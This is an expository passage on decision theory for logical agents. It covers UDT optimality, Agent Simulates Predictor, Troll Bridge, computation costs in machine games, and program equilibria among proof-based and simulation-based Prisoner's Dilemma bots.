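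Plain UDT can't discover this because PA can't prove that UDT takes action 1. By the fixed-point theorem, "UDT takes action 2" is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, which states that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. This is false, but PA can't refute it. If the player is given ¬□□⊥ as an extra axiom and the copy is left unchanged, the player can prove that the copy takes action 1. It follows that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so the player takes it and wins.

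*Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein's follow-up, largely answers the objection that φ in the optimality theorem is an answer key, and that any sensible agent does well with an answer key. It shows that UDT does at least as well as any rival theory T on any provably extensional problem, provided UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove what T does on the problem and which outcome it gets. This is because extensionality lets UDT prove that it would get T's outcome by taking T's action. Its search then stops either at that action-outcome pair or at an earlier one, whose outcome is at least as good.

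According to notes added to the follow-up, the same family of axioms is enough for every problem. The axioms have the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with *n* boxes in front of it. For any sentence of GL with no open slots, the axiom with a large enough *n* is strong enough to prove or refute it, a fact the notes attribute to the logician George Boolos. The axioms assert stronger forms of PA's consistency as *n* grows, and the example above needed only *n* = 2. The result also holds for versions of UDT that first take any action they can prove they won't take, as Slepnev's agent does.

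Each version of UDT still has an evil problem of its own, which a version with a larger *n* can solve, so no version solves them all. Sjölander's *personal decision theory* has the same limit. It tells people to maximise their own estimate of what their utility would be under each act. Sjölander proves it optimal if those estimates are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act. An evil problem built from a copy of the theory meets the second condition but can't meet the first. If the player and the copy both had correct estimates, both would take the winning action, and because they matched, that action would no longer win.

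## Handling problems that respond to an agent's reasoning or computing cost

Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers environments that run the agent and reward it for what it does. An environment can also reward an agent for what someone can prove about it, for how it reasons, or for how little computing it uses. Two programs that act alike can then receive different rewards, even if the problem doesn't mention a decision theory.

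### Two universes that no agent wins

Patrick LaVictoire, who also worked on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a pair of problems in which an agent chooses between an action a and its alternative, ¬a:

- **Universe 1** gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- **Universe 2** gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes ¬a.

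A one-line program that always returns a wins in Universe 1, and a one-line program that always returns ¬a wins in Universe 2. But no modal decision theory (one that knows its universe only through what PA proves about it) wins in both. For any such theory T, let X be the sentence "T takes a in Universe 1" and Y the sentence "T takes a in Universe 2".

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement of the form □p would be true. T would then get the same answers about both universes and do the same thing in both. In symbols, □⊥ → (X ↔ Y).
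2. So if T takes a in Universe 1 and ¬a in Universe 2, PA is consistent: (X ∧ ¬Y) → ¬□⊥. PA can prove this.
3. To win in both universes, T needs □X and □¬Y. Together with step 2, these give □¬□⊥, which states that PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. PA is consistent, so T fails to win in at least one universe.

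The proof doesn't show that T must choose badly. Suppose modal UDT looks for proofs about a before proofs about ¬a. It then takes a in Universe 1 and ¬a in Universe 2. Both actions are right, but UDT wins only in Universe 1, while the one-line program also takes ¬a in Universe 2 and wins. If PA were inconsistent, UDT's first search in Universe 2 would succeed and it would take a. PA can't rule this out, so it can't prove that UDT takes ¬a.

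Running the agent shows what it does, but searching for a proof shows whether a particular formal system can verify what it does, which also depends on how the program is written. Both universes therefore fail the swap test, and the optimality theorem doesn't apply to them. A problem like this also has to specify the formal system. A program that takes ¬a if and only if PA is consistent loses in Universe 2, but it would win if the universe searched for proofs in a stronger system that proves PA consistent. UDT would still lose there, because it would take ¬a only if the stronger system were consistent, and that system can't prove its own consistency.

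### An agent that can work out the prediction

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. The predictor can't run the agent in full, so it bases its prediction on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, however, can run the predictor in full and learn the prediction before choosing.

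An agent running UDT that can simulate the predictor might treat the prediction as a settled fact and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor knows enough about UDT to foresee this and leaves the other box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version, based on earlier work by Slepnev. In it, a program can be stronger by running a longer search or by having stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are PA, and the stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing,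 and takes the first action for which it finds one.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs |
| Agent takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the first column, the agent can't run the predictor's endless search, but it can reason about it. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so whatever the predictor proves about the agent is true. The agent's own search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome step by step. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if the predictor predicts it. This implies that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

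In the second column, the predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace its steps instead. If the predictor expects one box, PA proves that the opaque box is full and that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If the predictor expects two, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way, and ZFC has a short proof of this, which the predictor finds. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* shows the same loss when both sides have oracles in place of limited searches, so the loss doesn't depend on the length limit.

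A commenter on LaVictoire's post suggests that the second agent may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no grounds for trusting the prediction to match its choice. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" and can't prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

### Is it fair to penalise an agent for being hard to predict?

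The case against Agent Simulates Predictor is that it responds to more than the agent's decision. One program might return "one box" immediately, while another returns "one box" after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. In LaVictoire's second set-up, the predictor finds no proof of what the long program will return, so it leaves that program's box empty. The first program gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, even though both take one box, so the problem is code-dependent.

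That objection is a good defence of the long program, but a weak defence of the agent that actually loses. The predictor forecast that agent correctly, and the agent got $1,000 because it took both boxes. Any other program that took both would have got at most $1,000 more than the box held. The problem also differs from the prize for alphabetisers, which an agent can win only if it stops weighing consequences. Here an agent can weigh them and still win, if the predictor can follow how it decides.

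Defenders of the problem also point out that it resembles ordinary bargaining. Suppose a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't know how UDT works in detail but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The agent simulates her, predicts the 9 and writes 1. The better predictor gets only $1, even though the game doesn't punish it for its source code.

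Another defence is to consider a long series of such problems, each with more computing power available than the last. The predictor is a *logical inductor*, an algorithm from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It can learn a pattern in the outputs of long calculations well before it could run them. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will learn to predict this whatever the agent's source code, so in the long run only the agent's policy matters.

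In the series that defenders have in mind, the agent cares only about its winnings in the current instance, so it has no reason to build a reputation. The earlier instances matter only as evidence for the predictor. If the agent instead cared about its total winnings and met the same predictor every day, taking both boxes today would gain $1,000 but could cost $1,000,000 tomorrow. Even a follower of CDT would then take one box until the last day.

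Understood this way, the argument shows that the predictor eventually stops discriminating between programs with the same learnable pattern of choices. It doesn't cover a single encounter or the early part of the series, when the predictor hasn't yet learned anything. It also doesn't cover an agent whose choices depend on calculations that look random to the predictor, because the predictor can at best learn how often that agent takes one box.

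### Choosing a policy before working out the prediction

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that wins Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses the resulting early beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the better beliefs it will have after running the inductor longer. When it chooses the policy, the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will expect, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its choice.

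If the predictor has enough time to simulate the agent's choice of policy, the agent does best by choosing a policy that predictably takes one box. If the predictor puts the million in that box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent can take one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes otherwise. It then always finds the million and averages about $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent should take one box every time.

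The drawback is that someone has to decide how early the agent should choose. If it chooses too soon, its beliefs are too crude to choose well, but if it waits too long, it has already worked out the prediction. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify when to choose. An agent that chooses earlier can handle more problems of this kind but takes longer to settle on sensible policies.

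### Troll Bridge

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent's trouble comes from reasoning about the predictor. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), it comes from reasoning about itself. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is unpleasant but safer than an explosion. Sam Eisenstat worked out the mathematics. The payoffs are:

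| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent doesn't cross | 0 | 0 |

Written as programs, with a simplified agent, the problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return 10 if PA is consistent else -10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "if A() == 'cross' then U() == 10":
        return "cross"
    return "stay"
```

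The agent needs an oracle to tell it whether a proof exists. It doesn't look for proofs about staying because staying obviously pays 0.

Let p be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument shows that PA proves □p → p, and then applies Löb's theorem. Working inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves p, and that the agent crosses.
2. From its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to +10.
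3. PA then proves that crossing leads to −10 and that it leads to +10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved a contradiction. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves p, then p is true. This is □p → p.
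7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

The agent can therefore prove that crossing would destroy it. As long as PA is consistent, it finds no proof that crossing leads to +10, so it stays and gets 0. In a simpler version from a reader of Demski's post, the agent reasons that if it crossed, it would have to have proved that crossing is safe, and so that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up.

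Demski thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. He doesn't object to the refusal itself, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on PA proofs can't establish that.

This universe runs the agent once and checks a fact about arithmetic that no agent can affect. Despite the story about bad reasons, the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. The problem is therefore provably extensional, and a program that just returns "cross" gets +10. By the optimality theorem, UDT can also win if it has the right extra axiom, here that PA is consistent. If a troll instead checks whether PA with this axiom added is consistent, UDT refuses to cross again and needs a still stronger axiom.

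### An agent that can take risks also refuses

Demski shows that an agent that uses probabilities can also refuse to cross. It can refuse even if it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is inconsistent, which should make crossing worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute and probability 1 to anything it can prove. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. EDT can't calculate the expected payoff of an action that has probability 0, so Demski uses a "chicken rule" that makes the agent take any action it is certain it won't take. Slepnev's agent has a similar rule to protect it from worthless proofs. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

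Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. A proof that crossing is bad would thus make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing is bad. It becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, whatever probability it would otherwise have given to its logic being inconsistent. The argument still holds if the penalty for the explosion is only a millionth of a point.

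Having the agent sometimes cross at random doesn't fix this, since the troll can treat random exploration as another bad reason to cross. Experience doesn't fix it either. Demski says an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again.

Unlike the first troll, this one reads the agent's code, or at least checks which line led it to cross, so two agents that both cross can get different payoffs. But the chicken rule never actually makes the agent cross, and the agent would be safe if it crossed because the odds looked good. It gives up 10 points to avoid a punishment it would never have received.

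### Whether the agent's reasoning is wrong

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a problem with the same structure and payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. It calls the agent's reasoning "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the agent imagines the action, infers that the search must have succeeded, and concludes that PA is inconsistent. The inference is valid, but it doesn't seem to be what we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

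Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against the sacrifice. A critic in the comments replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly reason this way. Demski agreed for cases where the player has some independent reason to associate the move with bad play. He still thinks the reasoning is crazy if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks bad.

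Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept the agent's conclusion. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer that PA is inconsistent, so these defenders see nothing wrong with the agent inferring it too. They consider the problem unfair. This defence is fairly convincing for the first agent, which can act only on proofs. It's much weaker for the second, which could have crossed as a calculated risk, and Demski puts more weight on that case.

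### What the remedies cost

An early idea was to trust whichever "what would happen if" claim had the shorter proof. Eisenstat built his example to refute this. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length, the proof that crossing goes badly is short, while any proof that it goes well must be longer than the agent's limit, because the agent would find a shorter one and cross. LaVictoire's *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presents a revised version of the idea, but a note at the top says that Eisenstat has refuted that version too.

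Another suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the Löbian proof. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. Choosing a policy early has the same weakness, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as the time allowed for early beliefs keeps growing.

The agent could instead find the proof, notice the damage and restore its earlier beliefs. Demski objects by describing a predictor that leaves agents alone unless they realise what it is doing. If they do, it rewards one action and punishes every other. An agent that works this out and then erases the thought no longer knows which action to take, but the predictor still punishes it.

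*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) gets an agent across the bridge by modifying the logical inductor. Its author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to use exploration.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes that an agent should learn what its actions lead to instead of deducing it. The agent's expectations must match what happens when it takes an action, but they needn't match what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can expect to cross the next one safely, even if it can prove otherwise. Such an agent would sometimes disregard a valid proof about its own behaviour, and Demski had not worked out how to build such an agent. This still seems the most promising of the remedies, because it gives up only the assumption that creates the problem.

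### Games in which thinking costs money

None of these problems puts a price on thinking. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, do this directly. In their *machine games*, each player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, to play on her behalf. A complexity function assigns a number to each program on each input, which might represent running time, memory, the length of the program or the use of random bits. Player *i*'s utility has the form

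> *uᵢ*(*t*, *a*, *c*)

where *t* lists the players' private information, *a* their actions and *c* the complexities of all their programs. A player can therefore care about how fast her program runs, or only about whether it runs faster than her opponent's. A set of programs is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another program. Halpern and Pass don't charge players for working out which program is best.

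In Halpern and Pass's first example, a single player receives a random odd number and can say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Under ordinary game theory, she should work out the answer, however long the number is. But if testing the number costs $2 of computing, she nets nothing by testing, so she should decline. Guessing is worse, because about 3% of odd numbers of the size they consider (just over 30 digits) are prime, so always answering "composite" would lose about $27 on average.

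For any particular number, however, some program prints the correct answer without calculating anything and earns the full $2. The best program to choose before seeing the number is therefore not the best program for that number. In an ordinary game without computing costs, a strategy that is best overall is also best for each piece of private information a player might receive.

In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays 0. A program that always plays the same move has complexity 1, a program that randomises has complexity 2, and each player's utility is her payoff minus her program's complexity. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Here are one player's utilities after the charge:

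| | Opponent randomises evenly | Opponent always plays rock |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise evenly | −2 | −2 |
| Always rock | −1 | −1 |
| Always paper | −1 | 0 |

If both players randomise evenly, either can save 1 by always playing rock, because every move does equally well against such an opponent. Against any opponent, some single move does at least as well as any mixture and costs less, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them isn't winning and can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium. This holds for any charges, provided that the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more.

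The equilibrium can disappear even if randomising is free. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computing cost nothing and further steps cost something. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form *m*/2ᵀ, so it can't produce the 1/3 that the equilibrium requires. It can come very close by tossing the coin twice and playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it tries again, and if it runs out of free tosses it plays rock. If both players use this program, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching, which is good enough for most purposes. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under certain natural conditions, including free randomisation.

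Penalizing computation can also create equilibria. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, and defecting against a cooperator gives 5. Ordinary game theory predicts defection throughout. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The obvious way to beat it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect for an extra 2 points, but that requires counting the rounds. If each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, an extra 2 points in round 51 are worth only about 0.01 at the start. If the penalty for remembering the round number is larger than that, counting isn't worthwhile, and both players can stick with tit for tat.

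Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this flexibility has a drawback. A game's designer can make any computable strategy the best one, whatever the other players do, by assigning a high enough cost to every other program. They reply that switching strategies has a real cost for people, which is true but justifies only costs of a realistic size.

### Telling a cost from a penalty

The clearest penalty on a way of reasoning is the "mind police" case in a footnote to Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). A powerful being destroys any agent that it judges to be using decision theory X. This is a punishment for using X, rather than a resource that using X consumes, as a computer consumes electricity. The charge for randomising in rock-paper-scissors is harder to classify because it formally resembles Nozick's rule against coin-flippers.

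A useful test is to imagine giving the agent the resource for free. If the rock-paper-scissors players have a free supply of random numbers, the reason for the charge disappears, and so should the charge, which reflects how hard random numbers are to produce in that environment. If Nozick's player has a free coin, the opaque box is still empty, so that charge penalizes a kind of agent.

| Problem | What happens if the resource is free | Verdict |
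|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a number is prime | The player tests it and earns $2 | Cost |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a charge | Randomising evenly is an equilibrium again | Cost |
| Nozick's coin clause | The box is still empty | Penalty |
| Mind police | The agent still dies | Penalty |
| Troll that punishes the chicken rule | The bridge still blows up | Penalty |

The rate also has to be the same for everyone. A charge of ten cents per second of computing is a cost even if one theory needs far more seconds than another, because anyone who used that theory would have to pay for them. A charge of ten cents per second only for proof searches is a penalty, unless proof searches use more expensive equipment. Since an author can make almost any program win by choosing the rates, she should base them on something measurable and fix them before deciding which theories to test. She should also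 report each agent's winnings before and after the charge, so readers can tell whether an agent chose badly or just spent a lot on computing.

The test doesn't settle LaVictoire's universes or Agent Simulates Predictor, because the observer is the one with limited resources in those problems. Giving the agent more computing power wouldn't help a one-boxer whose reasoning is too long for the predictor to follow, but giving the predictor more would. If the predictor really can't follow the reasoning and would pay anyone whose one-boxing it could verify, the box is empty because the agent is hard to read, much as a borrower without records pays more for a loan. If the predictor could easily follow the reasoning but refuses to look at programs over a certain length, the empty box is a penalty on long programs. In both cases, an agent that knows the limit can avoid the loss by reaching its decision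 through reasoning the predictor can check.

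## Writing a program for opponents who will read it

Unlike the predictors and trolls discussed so far, another player has a stake in how a problem turns out. If two people each submit a program to play a game for them, and each program receives the other's source code, each program is part of the other's environment. Each author decides, for her own benefit, what her program checks in the other's code.

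### The program game

Suppose the underlying game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players who simply choose an action both defect and get 1. In the *program game*, they submit programs instead. Write *p*(*q*) for the action that program *p* returns when it reads program *q*. If the players submit *p* and *q*, the actions are *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and player 1 gets *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)). The pair is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only her own program. For player 1, this means that for every program *p*′,

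> *u*₁(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)) ≥ *u*₁(*p*′(*q*), *q*(*p*′))

In an ordinary game, a player who switches actions can take the opponent's action as fixed. Here the opponent's action is *q*(*p*′), so switching programs can change it.

Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program equilibrium*. He observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. He allowed only programs without loops, so every program returns an action.

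Reading code adds equilibria but doesn't remove the old ones. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because a DefectBot ignores the opponent's text and no other program can score more than 1 against it. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium of the underlying game, the programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

### Matching the opponent's text

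Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the one now called CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source_of_CliqueBot:
        return C
    return D
```

Two CliqueBots get 3 each. This pair is an equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches to one gets at most 1.

The authors have to agree on every character, even in the comments. An author can have her program accept a list of other source texts, but she has to know them in advance, and those programs have to accept hers.

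Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In *49*, a podcast interview with Caspar Oesterheld, Filan (2026) describes a tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which programs looked for particular words, and thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

### Cooperating on a proof

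A program can instead look for a proof of what the opponent will do. FairBot, which goes back to unpublished work by Slepnev, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Its search has no length limit, so it isn't strictly a program. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation", is the bounded form:

```
def DupocBot(opponent):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
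            that opponent(DupocBot) == C:
        return C
    return D
```

As long as the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit either program, meaning that neither ever cooperates with an opponent who defects against it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. For the proof, let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

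1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so PA proves □A → B. Likewise, PA proves □B → A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed. The argument depends only on what the code does, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove a common core of facts about the match.

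Two DupocBots cooperate once *k*, the limit on proof length, is large enough, and their limits needn't be equal. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. Neither bot needs an endless chain of proofs about the other's proofs, which would never fit into *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues prove the result for a fully specified proof system, though they don't calculate how large *k* has to be.

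Critch, Dennis and Russell gave a variant that is easier to satisfy, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against an exact copy, both halves of that implication are the same, so the proof is trivial and doesn't require Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBot and opponents who would cooperate anyway

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that ignores its input and returns C, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this as a flaw, though some readers may find it admirable. It gives the facetious example of a person with a cold, who could say the virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody thinks she should repay it by infecting her friends.

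PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA, with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search finds nothing, and PA can't prove that a search finds nothing without assuming its own consistency.

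PrudentBot needs its check on DefectBot, or something like it. Suppose a program X bases its choice only on what PA proves about how the opponent plays against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X has the same information about both opponents, so it has to treat them alike. To tell them apart, it must check how they play against another program.

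### Running the opponent

Running the opponent's code seems simpler than proving things about it, but two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with one extra line:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each also has a probability ε of simply returning C, which ends the chain. Every earlier run copies that C, so both programs always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains ten runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the simulated choice in place of the opponent's last move.

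To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose that the opponent's program cooperates with probability *q* when it reads GroundedFairBot. The simulated run and the real run receive the same input and use separate random numbers, so nothing else about the opponent's program matters, as long as it halts. GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The opponent's average payoff is

> (ε + (1 − ε)*q*)(4 − *q*) + 1 − *q*

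| | Never cooperates (*q* = 0) | Cooperates half the time | Always cooperates (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 3 |
| ε = 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 3 |
| ε = 1/2 | 3 | 3.13 | 3 |

The payoff is a downward-curving function of *q*, and its slope at *q* = 1 is 1 − 3ε. Always cooperating is therefore best exactly when ε is at most 1/3. Above that, an opponent gains by defecting occasionally, because GroundedFairBot cooperates so often without looking. An author who compared only *q* = 0 with *q* = 1 would wrongly conclude that any ε up to 1/2 is safe. The limit also depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator had a payoff of 4 instead of 5, any ε up to 2/3 would be safe.

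GroundedFairBot has an advantage when the opponent is something like a large neural network, because anyone with the code can run the network even though it may be impossible to prove much about its output. The drawback is that GroundedFairBot gives DefectBot 5 points with probability ε.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that it does little harm if programmers who have never met choose different designs. DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another. For example, DupocBot and GroundedFairBot form the same kind of circle as two FairBots, because DupocBot's cooperation implies GroundedFairBot's. PrudentBot needs an adjustment because GroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It has to accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, for some θ no greater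 than 1 − ε.

| Program | What it reads | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a reworded version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The exact text | D | D | D |
| FairBot | Proofs about the opponent's play against it | C | D | C |
| PrudentBot | The same, plus proofs about play against DefectBot | D | D | C |
| GroundedFairBot | One simulated choice | C | D, but C with probability ε | C |

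### Cooperating unless there is a proof of defection

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, even though this rule sounds more trusting. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Oesterheld points out in the interview with Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in these programs. Two copies of such a program will both take whichever action it tries to prove its opponent takes.

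Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026: for every *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. Their proof system adds two constants to PA, one for each action, with an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1. The axiom doesn't specify which is which. The proof uses this symmetry:

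1. Take any proof and swap the two constants in every line. The result is a valid proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
2. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot's code. Swapping them in CupodBot's code gives DupocBot's.
3. If we swap the actions in both programs, every search succeeds or fails just as it did before. Both programs therefore return the opposite of what they returned before.
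4. For DupocBot against CupodBot, the swap produces the same match with the seats exchanged. CupodBot's action must therefore be the opposite of DupocBot's.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Another result from the same paper shows how easily an author can misjudge her own program. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. With a large enough limit, it defects against everyone, although Critch, Dennis and Russell stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would be true simply because its "if" part is false. DIMCID would therefore have the proof it searches for, and would defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, it follows by Löb's theorem that it does defect,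 whatever the opponent's code.

### Checking the theory by computer

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Readers need to examine only ten definitions to trust the results, since Lean checks the rest.

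The outcomes of some match-ups are still unknown, because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails. It can't always do this within the search's own length limit. AntiBot, for example, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it finds none and defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true, but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer.

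This affects DupocBot when it meets CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except an opponent whose text is exactly CupodBot's. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, fails to find one and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must find a proof of at most *k* characters that CupodTrollBot's own *k*-character search will fail. Finding one would settle the open question in logic of whether the system can prove in about *k* characters that it contains no contradiction of about that length.

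PrudentBot has the same problem when both of its proofs have the limit *k*. The second proof then has no stronger system to use, and nobody knows whether two such PrudentBots cooperate. An author who wants programs like DupocBot to cooperate with her program should therefore avoid making its cooperation depend on a failed search.

### Which outcomes an equilibrium can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a result that nearly any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. It relies on each player's *minimax* payoff, which is the most she can get when the others try to keep her payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the opponent can always defect.

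> **Folk theorem for program games.** Players can get a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they could get those payoffs by choosing actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least her minimax payoff.

The programs in the proof resemble CliqueBot. Each one compares the opponent's text with the expected text. If the two match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. Otherwise, it punishes the opponent.

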